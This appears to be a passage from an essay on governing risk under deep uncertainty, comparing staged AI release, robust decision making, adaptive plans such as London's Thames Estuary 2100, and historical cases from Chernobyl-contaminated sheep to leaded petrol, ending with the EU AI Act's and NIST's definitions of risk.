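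Suppose a company has built an AI system that is either benign or harmful, and nobody can tell which until people use it. The company can release it to everyone, withhold it, or release it to a few customers and expand if nothing goes wrong. The first two plans are fixed. The third, staged release, is adaptive because the company's next step depends on what it observes. The table gives invented values for the effect on society, where 0 means no change.

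| | If benign | If harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | +10 | −50 |
| Staged release | +7 | −8 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 |

A staged release of a benign system is worth 3 points less than a full release because most customers have to wait. If the system is harmful, a staged release lets the company stop early, which reduces the damage from 50 points to 8.

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If $p$ is the probability that the system is harmful, then

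$$\begin{aligned} \text{Full release:} \quad & 10(1-p) - 50p = 10 - 60p \\ \text{Staged release:} \quad & 7(1-p) - 8p = 7 - 15p \\ \text{Withholding:} \quad & 0 \end{aligned}$$

Staged release beats full release when $p$, the probability of harm, is above 1/15 (about 7 per cent), and beats withholding when $p$ is below 7/15 (about 47 per cent). Two people who put $p$ at 10 per cent and 40 per cent can therefore agree on staged release. At 10 per cent, staged release is worth 5.5 and full release 4. At 40 per cent, staged release is worth 1 and full release −14.

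This can accommodate only so much disagreement. If one person put the risk from this system at 20 per cent and another at 0.12 per cent, as the worried and sceptical forecasters did for extinction, the first would want a staged release and the second a full one.

Some people would refuse to give $p$ any value. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage described a rule that they can use, based on regret. The regret of a choice is the difference between its outcome and the outcome of the best choice for the way things turned out. If $U_a(x)$ is the value of choice $a$ when the world is in state $x$, the regret is

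$$R_a(x) = \max_{a'} U_{a'}(x) - U_a(x)$$

If the system is benign, the best choice is full release, so a company that withheld it has a regret of 10. If it is harmful, the best choice is withholding, so a company that released it to everyone has a regret of 50.

| Regret | If benign | If harmful | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Staged release | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Withholding | 10 | 0 | 10 |

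The minimax regret rule is to pick the choice with the smallest maximum regret, which is again staged release.

### When the warning comes too late

Now suppose the company doesn't notice the damage until the loss from staged release has reached 40 instead of 8. The expected value of staged release falls to $7 - 47p$. It now beats withholding only if $p$ is below 7/47 (15 per cent), and beats full release only if $p$ is above 3/13 (23 per cent). No value of $p$ meets both conditions, so staged release is never the best choice. Full release is best when $p$ is below 1/6, and withholding is best when it is above. The person who puts $p$ at 10 per cent now prefers full release, and the person who puts it at 40 per cent prefers withholding.

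The maximum regrets become 50 for full release, 40 for staged release and 10 for withholding. Minimax regret therefore favours withholding, the most controlling of the three options.

In practice, a company might think that a warning will probably come in time. If $q$ is the probability that it does, the expected loss from the staged release of a harmful system is

$$8q + 40(1-q) = 40 - 32q$$

The person who puts $p$ at 10 per cent will prefer staged release if $q$ is above 53 per cent, but the person who puts it at 40 per cent will prefer it only if $q$ is above 92 per cent. They will therefore both prefer staged release only if the warning is very reliable.

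A prompt warning also does no good if nobody can act on it, for example because the company has already published the model's weights. For an adaptive plan to prevent a harm, people have to notice the problem and respond to it before the harm becomes irreversible:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{irreversible}}$$

Better monitoring shortens only the first of these times. The second can be much longer, as the planners of London's flood defences have found.

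### Testing plans against many futures

The company's problem has only two possible states of the world, but a real decision may have thousands. Planners have traditionally picked the most likely future and looked for the plan that does best in it. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed an alternative called robust decision making.

The method starts with several candidate plans. Analysts run each one through a computer model many times, changing the assumptions each time, and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then revise the plans and test them again. They want a plan that does tolerably well under most sets of assumptions, even if it isn't the best plan under any of them. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) describes the aim as making better decisions rather than better predictions.

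Researchers define "robust" in several ways. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) defines robustness as accepting a small fall in expected performance for a large improvement in the worst cases. In the original release example, someone who puts $p$ at 5 per cent would calculate an expected value of 7 for full release and 6.25 for staged release. She will choose full release if she maximises expected value, but if she wants a robust plan, she may choose staged release, giving up 0.75 in expected value to reduce the worst loss from 50 to 8.

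### A lake with an unknown threshold

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared optimal, precautionary and robust strategies in a simple computer model. In the model, the people of a small town beside a clear lake want development, which will add phosphorus to the water. If the phosphorus concentration passes an unknown threshold, the lake will suddenly turn cloudy and may never recover.

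ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university course exercise based on the paper, sets out the equations. If $X_t$ is the concentration of phosphorus in year $t$, $b_t$ the natural inflow, which averages 0.1, and $L_t$ the pollution that the town allows, then

$$X_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 0.2X_t + b_t + L_t & \text{if } X_t < X^{\text{crit}} \\ 0.2X_t + b_t + L_t + 0.25 & \text{if } X_t \geq X^{\text{crit}} \end{cases}$$

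A fifth of the phosphorus stays in the lake from one year to the next. Once the concentration reaches the threshold $X^{\text{crit}}$, the lake also recycles phosphorus, which adds 0.25 a year. Each unit of pollution adds 1 to the town's benefit, and each year the lake is cloudy subtracts 10.

The town sets three numbers: the amount of pollution allowed at first, the yearly increase, and the safety margin to keep below the estimated threshold. It measures the lake every year and revises its estimate.

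Suppose scientists study neighbouring lakes and conclude that the threshold lies between 0.3 and 0.9, most probably near 0.8. If the town trusts them completely, its optimal strategy is to allow 0.31 units of pollution at once and add up to 0.027 a year. That works well if the threshold is really 0.9. If it is 0.3, the lake turns cloudy almost immediately. The concentration starts at 0.125, so after a year it is about

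$$0.2 \times 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.31 = 0.435$$

Stopping all pollution would not clear the lake. With the extra 0.25 from recycling, the concentration would settle at $(0.1 + 0.25)/0.8$, or about 0.44, which is still above the threshold. If the threshold were 0.9, a cloudy lake would clear soon after the town stopped polluting. The town doesn't know the threshold, so it doesn't know whether it could undo a mistake.

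The exercise compares this strategy with a cautious one that starts with almost no pollution, increases it slowly and keeps a larger safety margin. The author could not fully reproduce the published results and had to guess the cautious strategy's settings from a graph, so the figures are only a rough guide.

| Regret in the course exercise | Threshold is 0.3 | Threshold is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the scientists | 293 | 0 |
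| Start cautiously | 0 | 8 |

If these were the only two strategies and the only two possible thresholds, the town should trust the scientists only if it thinks the odds that they are right are better than about 37 to 1.

Lempert and Collins tested three ways of looking for a robust strategy: giving up some performance to depend less on the assumptions, performing acceptably over a wide range of futures, and keeping options open. All three led to similar strategies. They thought these captured the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its shortcomings. The principle holds that people should avoid a possible serious harm before they have proof of it. They concluded that a robust strategy may be better than the optimal one when the uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough alternatives. When the scientists' estimate is good, the optimal strategy performs better,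 and a town that is cautious gives up some development.

Other researchers have found similar problems with optimising. According to Uncertain Futures' *The Lake Problem*, Peterson, Carpenter and Brock showed in 2003 that people who maximise expected utility can repeatedly cause a lake to collapse if they are uncertain about its threshold. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* also found that the strategy with the highest expected utility did much worse under deep uncertainty.

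The town that trusted the scientists was also following an adaptive plan, so the lake example isn't simply a case of adaptive plans beating fixed ones. The town measured the lake every year and cut pollution sharply when it discovered its mistake, but by then the lake was already cloudy. The cautious strategy did better because the town began with less pollution and left itself more room for error. So the model supports slow, reversible steps much more strongly than it supports monitoring alone.

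Another weakness of monitoring in this model is that the town learns little about the threshold until the lake is close to it. Under the exercise's formula, before an added cap is applied, a measurement taken 0.1 below the threshold has nearly three times the error of one taken at the threshold, and a measurement taken 0.2 below has about 55 times the error. This is a particularly harsh form of Collingridge's dilemma, since the town has to approach the danger to find out where it is.

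### Signposts and triggers

Robust decision making helps planners compare strategies, but they also need to know when to switch. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two earlier methods to help them decide. Planners first define success and work out when each possible action would stop achieving it, which is the action's "sell-by date". They then draw a diagram, similar to an underground railway map, showing which actions could follow one another. They monitor signposts, such as sea level, and take the next action when a signpost reaches a set value, called a trigger.

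Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in droughts. They estimated that current policy would be adequate for about 30 years, though some actions could extend the supply.

| Action | Adequate until about |
|---|---|
| Raise the lake by 0.1 metres | 2050–2060 |
| Use water more efficiently in the surrounding regions | 2050–2070 |
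| Raise the lake by 0.6 metres in spring | 2070–2090 |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 metres in spring | After 2100 |
| Grow crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 |

Building for a rise of 1.1 metres straight away would be expensive and might prove unnecessary. The government could start with efficiency and prevent building on land that a higher lake would flood, so that it could still raise the lake later. Useful signposts would include the area of farmland and the crops grown, because these change slowly and are easy to measure.

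Haasnoot and colleagues also considered people with different values. A "hierarchist", who wants the government to control the water, would eventually raise the lake. An "egalitarian", who puts the environment first, would change the crops or move the farms. An "individualist" would rely on new technology. The researchers found that all three could accept more efficient water use as the first step.

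People with different values can agree on an action here, just as people with different estimates of $p$ could in the release example. But the three characters were the researchers' simplifications, and real farmers might object to the first step too. The agreement is also temporary, because somebody eventually has to decide whether to raise the lake.

### The plan for the Thames

The Environment Agency, which oversees flood defence in England, has followed an adaptive plan for London and the Thames Estuary since 2012. London relies on river walls and on the Thames Barrier, a row of gates that the Agency closes against storm tides. As the sea rises, the Agency will have to close the gates more often, which leaves less time to maintain them. It will also have to raise the walls and eventually improve or replace the barrier. The London Climate Change Partnership (2021) notes that the plan includes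 pathways for a sea-level rise of more than four metres.

The signposts are ten indicators, including sea level, river flows and the number of people and buildings on the floodplain. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that officials review conditions every five years and update the plan every ten. The Agency has fixed the wall heights for each stage, but the deadlines depend on how fast the sea is rising, and the Agency may bring them forward if the projections get worse.

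A review in 2021 found that the sea was rising faster than before. The University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) reported that the sea could rise by as much as 1.15 metres by 2100 under a high climate change scenario. The Environment Agency changed the plan two years later, as its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes.

| | Plan in 2012 | Plan in 2023 |
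|---|---|---|
| Raise the walls upstream of the barrier by | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the future of the barrier by | 2050 | 2040 |
| Leading options for the barrier | Upgrade it, or build a new one at Long Reach | All options remain open |

The Agency moved the decision about the barrier to 2040 to leave enough time for planning and approval. The new or improved barrier has to be working by 2070, so the response alone takes about thirty years. If the sea began to rise much faster in 2045, the Agency might notice promptly and still be unable to build quickly enough.

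Keeping the options open also has a drawback. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the Agency needs rights to land for every option until it chooses one, and land along the estuary is in great demand. The Agency has identified two areas downstream where a new barrier might go, covering four and seven square kilometres.

An adaptive plan suits the Thames well because the sea rises gradually and officials can measure the rise decades before the water overtops the walls. Haasnoot and colleagues warn that changes in extreme events, such as peak river flows, are much harder to detect because these events vary so much from year to year. A company releasing a new kind of AI system may have no indicator as informative as a tide gauge.

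The Agency is also working towards a standard of protection that it has mostly fixed in advance. Like California's grid operators, it adapts to stay within a limit. The plan is therefore closer to good risk management than to navigation with an open destination, although the 2023 update added environmental and social aims.

The Environment Agency has kept up its reviews, and its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) lists a summary of the fifteen-year review, added in August 2026. This shows that a public body can keep revising a plan for more than a decade, but not that London is safer than it would have been under a fixed plan, such as building much higher walls in 2012. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier group of researchers who thought that monitoring a single plan can't prove a planning method works unless a competing plan runs in parallel.

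### What the modeller still chooses

Someone has to choose which futures to include in a model, and that choice can determine the result. Suppose the company's analyst treats a timely warning and a late one as separate possibilities. The maximum regret of staged release is then 40, and the minimax regret rule selects withholding even if the chance of a late warning is one in a million. Because the rule ignores probabilities, anyone who can add an extreme scenario can change the decision.

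Kaplan and Garrick could object that analysts who claim to do without probabilities still use them when choosing which cases to test. An analyst who tests lake thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9 has presumably judged other values too unlikely to matter. This is a fair criticism of any claim that robust methods avoid judging likelihood, but it doesn't count against adaptive plans, since staged release had the best expected value for a wide range of probabilities.

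The choice also depends on which options are listed. Suppose the analyst in the original example adds a fourth option, an expensive defence programme that yields −20 if the system is benign and +5 if it is harmful. Its maximum regret is 30, so nobody using the rule would choose it. But it raises the best possible outcome in the harmful case from 0 to 5, which increases the maximum regret of staged release from 8 to 13. Withholding still has a maximum regret of 10, which is now the lowest, so the analyst would switch to it. Many decision theorists think a sound rule shouldn't let an option that nobody would choose change the choice between the others.

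People can also dispute the values in the table. Someone who thinks the harm is ten times as bad would replace −50 with −500 and −8 with −80. If she puts $p$ at 10 per cent, staged release has an expected value of −1.7, so she would withhold the system even though she agrees with the first person about the probability. Staged release could reconcile people with different estimates of $p$ only because they used the same scale of harm.

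Standards of success raise the same difficulty. Lempert and Collins treated a regret of up to 12 as acceptable in one of their tests. The cautious strategy passes this test in the rerun by ENGS 199.20, but with a limit of 5 it would fail if the threshold were 0.9. Haasnoot and colleagues found that allowing a water shortage once every ten years, a looser target than their original estimates implied, let the existing policy last for about 50 years instead of 30. They add that politicians sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to tell whether a plan is working.

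People can also disagree about what the model should cover. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* includes disputes about a system's boundaries in its definition of deep uncertainty. The lake model, for example, contains only one town, and a village downstream that drinks the water might want to be included.

The Environment Agency accepts that flood risk will grow in some marshes in the outer Thames estuary, because higher walls there would protect very few properties. None of the agency's ten indicators can show whether this is fair to the people who own property there.

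## Case histories of earlier technologies

Historians, unlike modellers, can study only what people actually did, but they can check whether an official forecast came true and, if it didn't, who noticed and how long the correction took.

### The three-week forecast

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern and western Britain. The government first said there was no danger to health. On 20 June it banned farmers in parts of Cumbria and North Wales from moving or slaughtering their sheep, and said the ban would last three weeks. According to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*, restrictions like these covered about 9,800 holdings with more than four million sheep. The last restrictions ended on 1 June 2012.

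The arithmetic behind the forecast was sound. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains that lambs get rid of about half the caesium in their bodies every 12 days. If a lamb starts with a concentration of $C_0$ and eats no more caesium, then after $t$ days it has

$$C(t) = C_0 \times 2^{-t/12}$$

Officials had found 1,500 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, above the limit of 1,000. The formula gives about 450 after three weeks.

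But the lambs did eat more caesium. Scientists had mainly studied caesium in lowland clay, which binds it so tightly that grass can't take it up. In the acid peat of the Cumbrian hills it stays mobile, so it kept passing from the soil into the grass and then into the lambs. Wynne reports in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that the scientists' mistake became apparent only over the next two years.

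Later forecasts were also too optimistic. Horrill and Howard (1991), in *Chernobyl fallout in three areas of upland pasture in West Cumbria*, found that the usual decay curve, in which contamination halves at regular intervals, no longer fitted well because contamination on the hills was falling more and more slowly. The curve had worked for farm crops over about 200 days. In 2000, edie's *Chernobyl fall-out will affect Europe for far longer than expected* reported that the time contamination took to halve in plants, water and young fish had lengthened from 1–4 years to 6–30 years.

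### What the farmers knew

Scoones uses a study by Brian Wynne to argue for living with uncertainty. Wynne and his colleagues carried out more than 50 interviews with farmers, farmers' wives, officials and scientists.

The farmers knew about grazing, though they weren't experts on caesium. Officials advised them to keep their lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer. Hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said the sheep would reduce it to a desert in days. Scientists also wanted to test whether bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium, would protect the sheep, so they spread it on plots of hillside and fenced the animals in. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition behind a fence and ruin the experiment.

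Wynne says the scientists later abandoned the trial for this reason. He also notes that their published paper suggests the bentonite may instead have caused the weight loss. The trial included untreated plots, so comparing the sheep on them with those on the treated plots could help settle which explanation is right.

Many farmers suspected that the caesium really came from Sellafield, the nuclear site on the nearby coast, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists answered them with an isotope test. Fallout contains caesium-137, which has a half-life of thirty years, and caesium-134, which has a half-life of about two. Fresh fallout from Chernobyl contained roughly twice as much of the first as of the second, whereas deposits from the 1950s had almost no caesium-134 left. If a fraction $f$ of the caesium-137 in a field came from Chernobyl and the rest was that old, the ratio of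 the two in 1986 was about

$$\frac{\text{caesium-137}}{\text{caesium-134}} = \frac{2}{f}$$

A ratio of 2 would mean that all the caesium came from Chernobyl, and a ratio of 4 that half of it did. For at least a year, officials said the test ruled out Sellafield as a source. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium was from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Beresford, Howard and colleagues (1992), in *The uptake by vegetation of Chernobyl and aged radiocaesium*, studied two sites in the restricted area that had received comparatively high fallout from both Chernobyl and earlier sources. The farmers were therefore partly right, although their view had come more from distrust than from measurement.

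Wynne concludes that people define a risk through their relationships with the institutions in charge, and that nobody should treat risk as something that exists objectively and can be measured unambiguously. His interviews explain why the farmers stopped believing the scientists, who had been confidently wrong twice and had not admitted it. But the case supports the weak sense of "socially constructed" much better than the strong one, because the caesium stayed in the grass whatever anyone believed, and Wynne himself calls the scientists' model false.

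In *Woolly thinking in the field* (Times Higher Education, 1996), the biologist Lewis Wolpert asked whether this was much more than a typical conflict between local people and the authorities. The question is fair, since people distrust remote officials in disputes that have nothing to do with science. Wolpert also complained that Wynne had not interviewed any scientists, but the notes to Wynne's article list scientists among the people interviewed.

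The failed forecast may be weaker evidence for navigating risk than it looks, because some ecologists told Wynne that they had known the caesium would persist and had said so to the government at the time. Wynne warns that who knew what is extremely complex. If the ecologists are right, a better prediction was available, and officials needed to listen to soil scientists as well as farmers.

### How the sheep controls ended

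The fixed limit kept contaminated meat out of the shops. Inspectors held a radiation monitor against each live sheep and used dye to mark those that failed, and nobody could slaughter a marked sheep until it passed a later test. The measurements were rough. One farmer told Wynne that 13 or 14 of his sheep had failed, but only three failed when the inspector tested them again. Still, Nisbet reports that inspectors checked more than 11,000 carcasses in 1989 and found none above the limit.

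Farmers bore much of the cost. They had to give five days' notice before selling sheep, and marked animals fetched low prices. According to Hansard (1991), the government had paid them over £8 million in compensation by April 1991.

In 1997 radiation specialists asked farmers and others about alternatives to the existing controls, such as giving sheep a slow-release dose of Prussian blue, a pigment that stops the gut absorbing caesium. Farmers or other groups rejected many of these, partly because they might harm the image of hill lamb as a natural product. Nisbet, who worked on the project, writes that for twenty years participants overwhelmingly favoured keeping the existing controls, which shows that people who are given a say in how to handle a risk may not want to change course.

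The Food Standards Agency finally changed the measure. It stopped asking whether each lamb was above 1,000 becquerels per kilogram and estimated how much radiation a person who ate a lot of this lamb would receive. The highest estimate was 0.21 millisieverts a year, compared with a usual benchmark of 1. A rough calculation shows why the two measures give such different impressions. Each becquerel of caesium-137 that an adult eats delivers about 0.000013 millisieverts, so 10 kilograms of lamb exactly at the old limit would deliver

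$$10 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.000013 = 0.13 \text{ millisieverts}$$

The agency concluded that the controls were out of proportion to the risk. As with deaths per ton and deaths per miner, both measures described the same facts, but the choice between them determined what the government did.

Nisbet thinks the original limit was right just after the accident, but that officials then kept it for years without questioning it. A scheduled review, like the one in the plan for the Thames, might have freed some farms sooner. Reviewers would also have had to consider that shoppers, after several recent food scares, might refuse to buy untested lamb. The case therefore supports a binding limit that must be reviewed.

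### Nanotechnology

Before Maynard worked on AI, he worked on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In November 2006 he and 13 other scientists published a paper in *Nature* called "Safe handling of nanotechnology". The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Spectre of Possible Harm Threatens Nanotech Development, Experts Say* summarises the five things they wanted researchers to develop:

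1. instruments that measure people's exposure to nanomaterials
2. methods for testing whether the materials are toxic
3. models that predict the effects of new materials
4. ways to assess a material's effects from manufacture to disposal
5. research programmes that concentrate on risk

This list is mostly about measuring hazards and exposure, as in conventional risk management. But Maynard also argued that the technology's potential would be wasted if the public lost confidence in the research. In *Ensuring success through safety* (Public Service Review, 2009), he called risk research and public engagement "key to navigating" the changes that new technologies bring. He had in mind genetically modified crops, whose fate had shown the power of public opinion.

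Several engagement programmes did take place. In Britain, a citizens' jury met in Halifax in 2005, and a Nanotechnology Engagement Group published its final report on such exercises in 2007. In 2008 researchers at Arizona State University and elsewhere organised panels in six places in the United States. Some of this work started before the *Nature* paper, so the paper can't have caused all of it.

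Maynard wrote in 2009 that no cases of harm from exposure to engineered nanomaterials had been documented. Soon afterwards, doctors in Beijing reported that seven women had fallen ill after working with a paste that contained nanoparticles, and that two of them had died. The doctors found nanoparticles in the women's lungs, but other scientists pointed out that the workshop was badly ventilated and that the women had also breathed other chemicals, so the cause remains disputed.

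The animal evidence is clearer. In 2008 Craig Poland, Maynard and colleagues injected mice in the abdomen with carbon nanotubes, which are tiny cylinders of carbon. Long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring similar to that caused by asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. The experiment didn't show that people would inhale enough nanotubes to be harmed, or that nanotubes cause cancer. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans and found too little evidence to classify the others.

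Nanotechnology has not had a crisis like the one over genetically modified crops. It is hard to credit risk research for the early years of this calm, because Maynard himself complained in 2009 of "substantially more talk than action" on safety. The *Nature* paper had asked for strategic research programmes within a year. More than two years later, the US National Academies were still calling for a national strategy.

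Public engagement does not convincingly explain the absence of a public revolt against nanotechnology either. The British and American panels involved few people, and polls at the time found that most Americans had heard little or nothing about the technology. There may have been no revolt because few people were paying attention. Manufacturers also bind many nanomaterials into solid products such as tyres, which limits exposure, and factories already had rules about dust.

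It may also be too early to know whether carbon nanotubes cause diseases that take decades to develop. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears more than thirty years after a person breathes the fibres. Companies began making carbon nanotubes in large amounts only in the 2000s, so a lack of cases so far is weak evidence that they don't cause such diseases.

Nanotechnology also raises the question of what counts as harm. Senjen and Hansen (2011), in *Towards a nanorisk appraisal framework*, object that chemical risk assessment leaves out privacy, who owns the technology and whether society needs it. A record of injuries would not reveal these problems. Surber (2023), in *Too Enabling to Fail*, describes how the European Union has since brought nanomaterials under its general law on chemicals. Companies now have to provide safety data on them, which is ordinary risk management.

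### The Tylenol poisonings

In the autumn of 1982, seven people died after someone put cyanide into capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller, in shops around Chicago. Slovic reports that newspapers and magazines ran more than 125,000 stories about the poisonings and that damage to the product's image cost its maker, Johnson & Johnson, more than a billion dollars.

In 1988, Roger Kasperson, Slovic and colleagues had named this process the social amplification of risk. They compared a harmful event to a stone dropped in a pond. The first ripple reaches the victims, the next the company responsible, and later ones may reach other companies or a whole industry. According to Slovic, the effects can spread when news coverage makes people more afraid, when campaigners take up the issue, or when people treat the event as a signal of worse to come. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider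 alarm because people understand trains, while a small leak at a nuclear waste store can cause far more because people may think it shows that the experts have lost control.

The anthropologist Steve Rayner objected to the metaphor of amplification. An amplifier makes an existing signal louder, so the metaphor suggests that society distorts a true risk. Kasperson and colleagues denied that they meant this. But it is hard to call a reaction amplified without some idea of what an unamplified one would be. This is a problem for Slovic, who denies that there is any objective risk.

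It isn't clear that people overreacted in the Tylenol case. Seven people had died, and nobody knew how many more the poisoner or others might kill, so shoppers who avoided the capsules in 1982 were responding to a real danger. Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles and introduced packaging that shows if it has been opened, and the government made such packaging compulsory for many medicines. In 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking another poisoned Tylenol capsule.

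Later research gave the framework partial support. In 1992 Ortwin Renn and colleagues examined 128 hazardous events and found that public reactions depended more on how many people had been exposed than on how many had been hurt. In 2003 Kasperson and colleagues reviewed fifteen years of research and noted that heavy news coverage does not by itself produce amplification, and that researchers had neglected the opposite process, in which a serious risk attracts little attention. They presented their work as a framework for organising findings rather than a theory that can predict which events will be amplified. Because researchers can apply the framework to almost any event afterwards, the Tylenol case illustrates it but does not test it.

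### Ozone-depleting chemicals

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. Scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica two years earlier but had not yet firmly established that CFCs caused it.

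The first limits were too weak to stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. But the treaty required governments to review the science at least every four years, and they soon tightened the limits.

| Year of agreement | Limit on CFCs in developed countries |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Cut by half by the end of the 1990s |
| 1990 | Phase out by 2000 |
| 1992 | Phase out by 1996 |

The treaty was binding in every version and restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Developing countries had more time to comply, and richer countries helped pay for the change. Monitoring continued after the phase-out. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had started to rise, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again within a few years.

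Protecting the ozone layer required both firm limits and revision. If governments had never revised the 1987 limits, the layer would have kept deteriorating, and a voluntary promise to keep learning would have given manufacturers little reason to stop making CFCs. The revisions differed from navigation in that the goal of eliminating the chemicals was not open to debate. The problem was also unusually manageable because a small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and some of them could profit from selling substitutes.

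### Commercial aviation

Aviation combines strict rules with constant revision. Airliner designers must show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. After a crash, investigators independent of the airline look for the cause, and regulators can then order changes to every aircraft of the same type.

In 1954, two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean. Engineers put another Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the metal cracked. They learned that repeated flights had weakened the metal, and manufacturers changed how they designed and tested aircraft. Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated that a passenger's chance of being killed on a flight fell from about one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

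Wildavsky recommended learning from failures, but the lessons come too late for the passengers whose deaths reveal the fault. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after software repeatedly pushed its nose down. The American regulator warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The regulator's analysts estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft, and the grounding lasted 20 months in the United States.

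The regulator had noticed the problem and was working on a repair, but the second crash happened before the repair was finished. Grounding the aircraft after the first crash would have prevented the second, so even people in an industry that is very good at learning sometimes have to suspend operations while they learn.

### Leaded petrol

In the 1920s, American companies began adding lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly. In October 1924, five workers who made the additive at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. The companies suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated.

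The committee reported in 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. On paper, its advice was close to navigating the risk, since it also warned that wider use over a longer period might reveal dangers it had not seen, and it urged the government to continue the research.

The industry, not the government, funded the continuing research on leaded petrol. The leading researcher was Robert Kehoe, whose threshold for safe exposure turned out to be wrong. The United States began to cut the lead in petrol only in the 1970s, partly because it damaged catalytic converters. Between 1976 and 1980, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37 per cent. The country banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

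A ban in 1926 would have prevented enormous harm, so the case supports firm control. It also shows that navigation works only if people other than the product's sellers look for its harms, and somebody has the power to act on the findings.

Rules can fail when they cover too little. Britain introduced rules on asbestos dust in the early 1930s, but they applied mainly to factories that processed asbestos and left out many people who worked with it elsewhere, such as builders. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999. Officials had reason for concern decades before they took adequate action, and the delay was damaging because the harm developed slowly and was hard to reverse.

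### Why a few cases can't settle the argument

Historians usually choose a case because something remarkable happened, and this can mislead them about how often a method works. Suppose governments tightly controlled 50 technologies and navigated the risks of another 50, and ten in each group ended in disaster. A critic of navigation could write a book about the ten disasters in the second group, and a critic of control could do the same with the first. Both books could be accurate, but a reader of only one couldn't tell that the two methods had failed equally often.

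Successes pose a similar problem. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, dealt with early genetic engineering in the 1970s. Biologists had paused some of their own experiments, and the federal government issued safety guidelines in 1976. A local board then held public meetings twice a week, and the city adopted stricter rules, including laboratory inspections. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The essay treats public participation as essential to building trust. But Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, and might have attracted the industry under different rules. Ann Arbor and Madison held similar debates but did not become centres on the same scale.

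None of the main cases has a proper comparison. We can't observe what would have happened in Cumbria if officials had listened to the farmers from the start, or how the nanotechnology industry would have developed without engagement programmes. For ozone, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated the alternative in 2009. In their simulation, people kept producing more CFCs every year, and about two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. This is useful evidence that controlling CFCs mattered, but it depends on the model and on how fast production would have grown. It also doesn't show whether a different treaty would have worked better.

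Countries sometimes treat the same technology differently, so their results can be compared. West Germany allowed the sale of the sedative thalidomide in 1957, while the American regulator Frances Kelsey kept asking for more evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of German children but very few American ones. However, people remember this case because the drug was harmful, and patients who miss out on a safe and useful drug seldom learn that it could have helped them.

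The historical record also lacks the case that most worries advocates of firm control, a disaster that nobody survives. Every society that historians have studied left survivors or records, so past recoveries can't show how people would cope with such a disaster.

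## How AI rules and debates define risk

Legislators have had to regulate AI without a long record of AI disasters. They borrowed their definition of risk, probability combined with severity, from product safety and engineering, which do have such records. The definition doesn't specify which harms to count or how much risk to accept, so people still have to decide. Several scholars have studied how people make and debate these decisions, and some infer that the most alarming claims about AI deserve little weight in policy.

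### Two official definitions

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines risk as a combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework defines risk as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and the size of the consequences.

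Neither text specifies how to combine the two quantities. A company could multiply them or draw something closer to Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, and either approach would satisfy both definitions.

NIST's definition of risk includes good consequences as well as bad ones, while the Act's covers only harm. Under NIST's definition, a hospital considering a diagnostic system would count the tumours the system might catch.

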